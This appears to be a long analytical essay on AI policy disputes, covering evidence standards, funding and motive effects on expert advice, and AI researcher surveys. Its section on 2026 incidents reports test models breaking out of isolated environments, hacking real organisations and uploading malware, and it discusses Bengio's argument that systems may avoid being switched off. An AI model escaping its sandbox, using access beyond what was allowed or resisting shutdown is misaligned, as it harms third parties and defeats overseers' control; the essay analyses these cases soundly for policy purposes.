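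*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, as saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. There is extensive evidence of discrimination in face recognition, but it does not show how much occurs in other uses, such as hiring or lending.

### Bengio's case for precaution

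Arguments about extinction are speculative in a stronger sense, because the systems they concern do not exist yet. Bengio defends acting on them anyway in his 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI system behave as its developers intend. Companies are racing to build one. A system with almost any goal may try to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Some people might also give a system dangerous goals on purpose.

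Bengio doesn't claim to know that AI development will end badly, but he argues that people who say there is nothing to worry about need very strong evidence because the stakes are so high. He says most of them offer only intuitions. He adds that laws and treaties take years to prepare, while AI can advance without much warning. He and most other researchers had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away.

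Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, puts the burden of proof on those who warn about superintelligence. The conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) criticises what it calls "speculative AI". Researchers have no agreed definition of human-level AI, and nobody has shown that a computer can reproduce human intelligence. Grba argues that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known, describes what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how one would arise. Grba also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose.

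That last objection misses Bengio's argument, which is that the system would seek control as a means to its other goals, not because domination is its purpose. Grba accepts as plausible a related worry that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't properly control. The objection about definitions is also weaker than it looks, because Bengio defines the danger by what a system can do. A system that is excellent at AI research and hacking could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Advances since 2024 have made such abilities much more plausible.

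Grba's stronger points are that experts disagree sharply about the evidence and that advocates often treat human interests as if they were all the same. But much of the paper traces AI speculation to science fiction, religious longing and "intellectual charlatanism". This labels the ideas as unserious without showing that they are false, since an idea that appears in science fiction can still be true.

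Sebastian Benthall, who supports regulating AI, makes a more specific objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He asks what would kill everyone. If the answer is an engineered virus, the argument depends on whether such a virus is possible and how well people could defend themselves against it, and AI researchers have not established either. If the virus is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, so anyone who is worried should want better public health as well as safer AI.

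Like the argument about nuclear winter, this one has steps that belong to different fields. Benthall is right that an expert on neural networks has no special authority on viruses, and an official who hears the argument should ask a virologist. But it would matter if AI brought the virus ten years sooner, because vaccines and monitoring take time to build. Benthall also recognises that the virus is only one version of the argument. In another, AI systems themselves take control, and he thinks social scientists should study how people could resist.

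Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of such events, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. If they are right, nobody can supply a probability to compare with the decision threshold, but an official can still work backwards from the threshold. If a pause in development is only worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 20 percent, a lack of data is a good reason to hesitate. If a reporting rule that imposes little burden is worthwhile above 0.1 percent, an official who rejects it has to be confident that the chance is lower, which is hard to justify without data.

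Bengio says that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid serious risks even before they are proven. This follows only when precaution sacrifices little compared with the expected loss. Bengio is willing to accept a somewhat later cure for cancer in exchange for safety. Someone who has cancer, or who thinks the catastrophe very unlikely, could reasonably set a higher threshold for precaution on the same evidence.

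### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became common during the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it.

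Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can quickly test whether a chatbot repeats slurs, but subtle bias in what it writes about different groups is much harder to find. A policymaker who waits for solid evidence will therefore tend to neglect whatever companies conceal and whatever is hard to study. Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation.

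Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as banning an ingredient limits what food makers may use. Process regulation governs how developers work, and is closer to requiring nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including registering advanced models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each. California has since required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

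The best defence of evidence-based policy starts from the harm that bad rules can do. A legislature that acts on a mistaken theory may restrict useful products, give large companies an advantage over small ones and fail to address the real danger. Rules are also hard to repeal. Without a standard of evidence, lawmakers may act on the most frightening story, and officials have no principled way to choose between one about extinction and one about falling behind China. Defenders therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. Restricting a chatbot achieves little if a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library.

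Casper and colleagues treat *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which 17 researchers published in 2024, as a leading example of the position they criticise. But those researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They also wanted better incident reporting and monitoring. Defenders of their approach have called on governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers. The two sides largely agree on the main practical question, which is whether a government should seek evidence before it imposes strict limits.

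A variation on the earlier example shows why evidence can be worth paying for. An official puts the chance of the $50 billion disaster at 3 percent, below the 4 percent threshold, and so rejects the $2 billion safety rule. But the 3 percent reflects ignorance about the technology, which has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Without more information, the expected loss is $1.5 billion. If a reporting rule revealed in time whether the technology was dangerous, the official would impose the safety rule only if it was, at an expected cost of $0.2 billion. The information is therefore worth up to $1.3 billion, even though the official was right to reject the safety rule on the evidence available.

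Reporting is less useful if the reports are unreliable or arrive too late. Casper and colleagues also underrate the costs when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since risk assessments and outside audits cost more than filling in a form. A reporting rule also needs some justification, though much less than a ban does.

### When test models entered real systems

After the break-ins of summer 2026, both sides could argue about actual incidents as well as forecasts. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

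Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic had set the models a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard test in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models got into the real systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that one model uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

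OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

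Anthropic revealed a fourth incident on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company had missed it in its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, and found no more in a wider search of 481 million. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly and not just been misled, because they pursued the task recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in those four cases. It also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

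These incidents show that current models can break into real organisations without a person directing each step, and that developers can fail to notice for months. They also show that a model can be acting on real systems even when it has been told it is in a simulation.

These cases don't establish that the models wanted to escape human control or had goals of their own. Developers had asked them to hack something, and they hacked the wrong target or, in OpenAI's case, broke through a barrier to do it. Bengio's argument that a system will pursue its goal in ways its developers did not intend predicts this kind of behaviour. But so does the more ordinary view that powerful software is dangerous when people configure it badly, so the cases do little to show which view is right. OpenAI's case is somewhat stronger evidence for Bengio's argument than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models had to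 defeat a barrier that worked.

Four cases in 141,000 transcripts also cannot establish a general accident rate, because nobody has said how many of those tests were actually connected to the internet, and models in ordinary use have safeguards that the tested models lacked. The incidents are even weaker evidence about extinction, which would require many further steps that no test has shown.

These cases are much better evidence for incident reporting. Anthropic's models had been inside other organisations' systems since April, but the company looked for such cases only after OpenAI published its own.

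## How funding, jobs and suspected motives affect who is believed

Officials learned about the break-ins of 2026 mostly from the companies whose models carried them out. Those companies had customers and investors to reassure, and they held nearly all the records. Governments often depend on experts who have something to gain or lose. Money can affect what these experts say and which of them get jobs that bring them into contact with officials. Suspicion about money can also lead officials to reject a sound argument because of who made it.

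### Who pays nuclear policy analysts

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris studied who funds nuclear policy advice in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They set out to test a suggestion by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions supporting the existing nuclear order receive funding and political support while those that depart from it do not. They surveyed the funding sources of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security, including the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, and interviewed analysts and grant managers.

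Egeland and Pelopidas report in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* that all 45 think tanks they examined acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Donors seeking to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison.

The figure is less striking than it looks, because so many governments rely on nuclear deterrence. Every NATO member has endorsed it as alliance policy, so a grant from almost any Western defence ministry could count. Even one from Norway, which hosted the 2013 Oslo conference, might count. Some of the think tanks got only a small part of their budget from these donors, and most do not disclose the exact amounts. Because all 45 took the money, Egeland and Pelopidas also had no unfunded group for comparison. Earlier research on the same subject, described in Responsible Statecraft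 (2021), was limited by similar gaps in disclosure, and the researchers said it did not prove donor influence.

The evidence of influence therefore comes from the interviews. Outright censorship was rare, but one analyst described how a major funder intervened and ended an entire project. Another, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*, said his institute went bankrupt when a government protected by another country's nuclear weapons abruptly withdrew its money. He was sure the reason was political, though the government might give a different account.

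Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. They had some reason to fear this, as one grant manager said that recipients know they may not get another grant if they are "very disloyal". Another grant manager, at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems, was "not that interested" in the research. The company paid to help its brand and hoped that think tanks would hesitate to harm its interests.

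These interviews are good evidence that some analysts hold back, since people seldom invent unflattering stories about themselves. They are weaker evidence of how many do, because frustrated analysts may have been more eager to talk. They also don't show that any government chose a different policy as a result.

Egeland and Pelopidas write that they value the work of many of the think tanks they studied, and that close ties to governments can help an analyst. According to Responsible Statecraft, though, they advise the public to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. That advice goes further than their evidence, and a reader who followed it would dismiss a report without opening it. Responsible Statecraft also has a position in this argument, since its publisher, the Quincy Institute, favours a less military American foreign policy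 and has campaigned for think tanks to disclose their donors. Pelopidas spoke at the institute's 2025 panel *Think Tank Funding in America*.

Pelopidas's earlier paper on academics, *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies*, defines self-censorship as "unnecessary boundaries on scholarly discourse". He thinks these boundaries do particular harm in nuclear policy, where secrecy already limits what citizens can find out and governments are committing future generations to live with the weapons. The definition is so broad that it could cover a scholar who has never thought of questioning deterrence as well as one who questions it privately and says nothing. Someone also has to judge which boundaries are unnecessary. The later interviews avoid these problems because the analysts themselves said they had held back, which is the kind of evidence Debnam found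 missing from claims about nondecisions.

### When funders choose people who already agree

Funders can change what officials hear without changing anyone's mind, because they choose which institutes and research questions to support, even if they have no say in the conclusions. Egeland and Pelopidas regard this as the most important effect of funding. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a report on one think tank's ties to the arms industry, told Responsible Statecraft that censorship becomes largely unnecessary "when you only hire people who agree".

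Suppose that 60 of 100 qualified analysts support a new missile and 40 oppose it. Donors fund half of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents, so 30 supporters and four opponents get jobs at think tanks, where they all say what they sincerely believe. An official who consults all 34 finds that 88 percent favour the missile, although only 60 percent of qualified analysts do.

If donors choose analysts who already share their views, an analyst's funding is not a sign of dishonesty, but agreement among funded analysts is less informative. An official can still learn from each analyst's reasons. A researcher could test whether donors select analysts or influence them by comparing what the same people wrote before and after receiving a grant. If their views stayed the same, selection is the better explanation.

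Funders may also have innocent reasons for their choices. A defence ministry that wants advice on running its nuclear forces will naturally hire people who think it should have them. But the sums involved give many people a stake in whether a country keeps such forces. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) reports that the United States expected to spend $634 billion on its nuclear forces between 2021 and 2030. It cites Stephen Walt, who observed in 1987 that the armed forces, arms contractors and defence think tanks had the most at stake in strategic debates and the greatest ability to shape them.

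### Company money in AI policy

AI companies have a good reason to be heard, because they know things about their systems that nobody else does. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI oversight in May 2023, two of the three witnesses came from companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The third was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the proposed rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

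Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this kind of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned industry influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought the companies' prestige made officials defer to them. The interviews record what the experts believed in 2024 and can't show how often the influence worked. But the experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, which is similar to Egeland and Pelopidas's finding that nuclear funders matter most through the questions they choose.

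The companies have since spent much more. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to slightly more than $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

AI companies and their investors have also begun spending money on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favoured strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want more safeguards. Wei's experts had worried mainly that companies would secure weak regulation or none. By 2026 AI companies were funding both sides of the debate over regulation,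 although the side that wanted fewer rules had announced far more money.

It is hard to tell how much this money makes politicians believe donors, since donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. There is better evidence that money gets donors access. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew donors were coming. The experiment did not test whether the donors then persuaded anyone.

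### Philanthropists and congressional fellows

The existential-risk camp also has rich supporters. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows who work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the programme shifted policymakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon denied that it was focused on existential risk.

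A fellowship can give a congressional office with little money for staff a knowledgeable assistant for free, and that assistant may write the memo or suggest the witnesses. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting its fellows who worked on AI. Such funding does not prove that a fellow followed a donor's wishes. As with the think tanks, donors more likely have an effect through selection, because they pay for expertise in the subjects that worry them. One could test this by comparing the memos and witness lists of offices that received fellows with those of offices that applied and got none.

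Some of these philanthropists also had personal ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. These ties are a reason to look carefully at how Open Philanthropy treats Anthropic, but they do not explain its interest in AI risk, which began years before Anthropic existed.

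AI ethics groups have generally had less to spend. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to one new centre at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, though it studies much besides existential risk. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, began ending grants on diversity and misinformation, two subjects close to the ethics camp's concerns.

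The gap may now be narrowing. In October 2025, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur launched Humanity AI, which committed $500 million over five years to subjects such as democracy, education, work and culture. Much of that will go to projects outside AI ethics. Similarly, much of the money from existential-risk donors pays for general work on technology policy. Any estimate of each camp's total funding therefore depends on many debatable decisions about what to include.

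### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Employers can affect which arguments appear in public even more directly than donors do. In 2020 Gebru, a co-author of the *Gender Shades* audit of face analysis software, co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. She, the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the kind of language model Google was building. They argued that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, that huge collections of web text contained prejudices nobody had checked, and that people would mistake fluent text for understanding.

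That November, Google managers told Gebru either to withdraw the paper or to remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and what exactly the objections were. She said she would take her name off the paper if Google met her conditions, and would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

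Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored research on making models more efficient and reducing bias. He also said the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before it was due, although Google required two weeks' notice.

Dean's objection to the content was partly justified. The paper repeated a widely quoted estimate of the carbon emissions from developing one Google model. In 2021 Dean and other researchers calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. They worked for the company being criticised, but they also had data that outsiders lacked. The error affected one example in a paper with many other arguments.

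Dean's account of the procedure was less convincing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Later that December Reuters reported that Google had added a special review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. Independent reviewers accepted the paper for an academic conference, which published it in March 2021.

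Researchers don't usually lose their jobs over a weak literature review or a late submission, and Google also cited an email Gebru had sent to colleagues as a reason for her departure. A conflict over management and a wish to avoid embarrassing research could both have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much. Google did not keep the paper's argument from policymakers. The dispute made the paper famous, and within weeks several members of Congress had written to the company to ask about Gebru's treatment. Researchers without Gebru's reputation might have quietly withdrawn their papers without anyone outside the company knowing.

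Companies can also influence people who have already left. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 to warn about AI, refused to sign, which could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it in May 2024.

### Whether the nuclear freeze served Moscow

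Campaigners without rich backers can still face suspicion about whom they serve. The motive charge is the claim that listeners should discount an argument because of what its speaker stands to gain. Critics often made this charge against the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed the nuclear freeze in 1980. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched to Central Park in New York to demand disarmament. In October President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the movement. In November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held ballots on them. That month Reagan also said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. One of his sources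 was an article in *Reader's Digest* about the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

The House Intelligence Committee had already questioned the FBI and the CIA about this. Its chairman, Edward Boland, reported in December 1982 that the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the freeze movement. In a report released in March 1983, the FBI described Soviet attempts to influence American peace groups, partly through the small American Communist Party, but concluded that Moscow did not control the movement.

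There was some truth in the accusation, but not enough to justify Reagan's version of it. The Soviet government liked the idea of a freeze, which is only weak evidence that a freeze would have harmed the United States, since two rivals can both gain from an agreement. Critics also had objections that officials could have assessed without considering anyone's loyalty or the KGB's involvement. A freeze would have left Soviet medium-range missiles facing Western Europe before NATO had deployed its own, and inspectors would have struggled to verify that factories had stopped making warheads.

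The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The proposal had reached Congress despite accusations about its supporters' motives, though the accusations may have discouraged some people from supporting it.

### The charge that extinction warnings are an industry strategy

AI companies now face the unusual accusation that they exaggerate the dangers of their own products for their own benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts this with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns against harm from automated systems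 already in use.

Kayser-Bril's best example is Elon Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and started his own AI company that year. OpenAI would have been another example. Altman was publicly asking for regulation in 2023, while documents obtained by *Time* showed that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kayser-Bril writes that official documents from before the boom, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But in October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The argument had therefore reached the White House several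 years before AI companies could have gained much from it. As evidence that the strategy worked, Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But the final Act placed extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger came from, and argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth of geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. But Ball also traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI. Ball makes a better point, similar to Benthall's about viruses, that people who build AI models may know little about how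 governments, armies or markets would respond to them.

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who called Dario Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", had already accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. According to this theory, companies talk about danger to get rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If so, the leading companies should support laws on catastrophic risk, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It also supported SB 53 in 2025, but that law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not most of its smaller rivals. A company can still gain from such a law, for instance by winning customers who want a cautious supplier.

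Sacks is open to the same charge. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he held hundreds of investments in companies with links to AI. Strict AI rules might make those investments less valuable. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario and belongs to the existential-risk camp, answered these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid.

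Early warnings are strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell products. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate about superintelligence and how to prevent disaster. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped the organisations working on AI could cooperate on safety. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that AI laboratories might form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley remembers that Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money. If that memory is accurate, Brockman did not yet see warnings as a way to attract investors.

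People can hold a belief sincerely and still mention it more often when it is useful to them. Amodei's views in 2013 don't explain why Anthropic issues a particular warning in a particular month, or why it favours one remedy over another. A belief that AI will become extremely powerful is a good reason both to fear it and to start an AI company, so the two often go together.

Alexander's examples of independent experts vary in strength. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google for ten years before leaving in 2023 to speak about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who spent his career at a university, is a better example. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very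 near term". Alexander also mentions Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, which shows that running an AI company does not lead everyone to the same public position.

Coxon responded to the suspicion in his September thread, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that executives and senior researchers often soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, they have been understating their fears in public, as the nuclear analysts did with their doubts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exaggerate to impress customers, though he is only one witness to what they say in private.

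### Checking the survey

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers to show that people outside AI companies are worried too. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He says that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

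The survey is real and is part of a series that AI Impacts, a research project, has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or journals. It also wrongly describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time, since the project's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in that earlier round gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Alexander's "over half" is therefore close to earlier results, but a slightly different question could have produced "under half".

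Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 round as an example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and about 15 percent took part. Researchers who already feared AI may have been more likely to respond. To reduce this bias, the team mentioned only the future of AI progress in the invitation and paid respondents. Grace also separately examined respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so committed activists can't have produced the result.

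The same finding makes the number less useful as a forecast. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, they may simply be choosing a small round number. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She argues that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and she is right. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given less than 10 percent, about 6 to 8 percent of all those invited, or well over a thousand people, would still have given 10 percent or more.

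Critics also object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. He was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions.

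A University College London survey with a different question gave a very different picture. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent). Asked about AI as a whole, 87 percent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

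The London survey also has problems. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3 percent of the 99,516 invitations. They sorted the written answers into about 50 categories, which made it hard for any one worry to get a large share, and they counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) separately from existential risk.

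Both results can be accurate. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Officials would think the field was alarmed if they saw only the AI Impacts survey, and calm if they saw only the London one. Each team asked about what it considered important. AI Impacts has received money from donors concerned about existential risk, and Grace replies that there is little incentive to please them because funding for such surveys has been easy to find. That is a good answer to the suspicion that her team slanted the results, but donors can still affect which questions anyone asks, as they do in nuclear policy. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

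Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" needs a comparison between the two groups, and the figure of 1,580 does not provide one. Grace compared them for 2023, and the median estimate was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a smaller study, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or their views may be skewed by spending too much time among people who agree with them.

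All of these studies predate the events of 2026. Later evidence suggests more concern, though not always about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophe" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

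### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters when an official has to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent tester would raise an alarm 60 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 15 percent of the time if it were safe. The tester's alarm therefore multiplies the odds of danger by four and raises the official's estimate to about 31 percent. A company that profits from seeming powerful might raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 64 percent of the time if it were safe, so its alarm would raise the estimate to only about 12 percent.

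The official is right to discount the company's warning heavily. But the estimate never falls below 10 percent, because even a self-interested warning is at least as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. People who argue that extinction is unlikely because AI companies profit from talk of it are treating weak evidence for the danger as evidence against it.

An argument whose steps anyone can check requires much less trust in the speaker. Bengio's claim that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off would be equally good or bad whoever made it. Outsiders can't easily check Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so it matters that the admission does his employer little obvious good. A company's assurance that its unreleased model is safe also requires trust, but the company has a financial motive to give it.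 Most arguments that reach officials combine reasoning that anyone can check with claims that require trust. The speaker has chosen which facts to include, so a motive can be a good reason to look for missing evidence even when every stated step is sound.

Giving up money is a sign that a speaker is sincere, but it does not show that the speaker is right. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. His willingness to risk $2 million is good evidence that he believes this, but an official who wants to know whether the estimate is close to correct still has to examine his reasons.

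## What has been wrongly shut out and wrongly let in

Whether an argument was wrongly shut out or wrongly let in depends on whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision. An official can reject an argument for good reasons and later discover that it was true. Similarly, a doctor who advises against an operation with a 1 percent chance of success has given good advice, even if the patient has the operation and recovers.

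The available evidence has to include whatever an official could easily have found out. Otherwise, an agency could excuse any decision by not looking. Whether an argument was wrongly shut out or let in also depends on what the speaker was asking for. An official may be right to fund a study of a danger without yet spending billions to prevent it. If the evidence is still in dispute, the case is unresolved.

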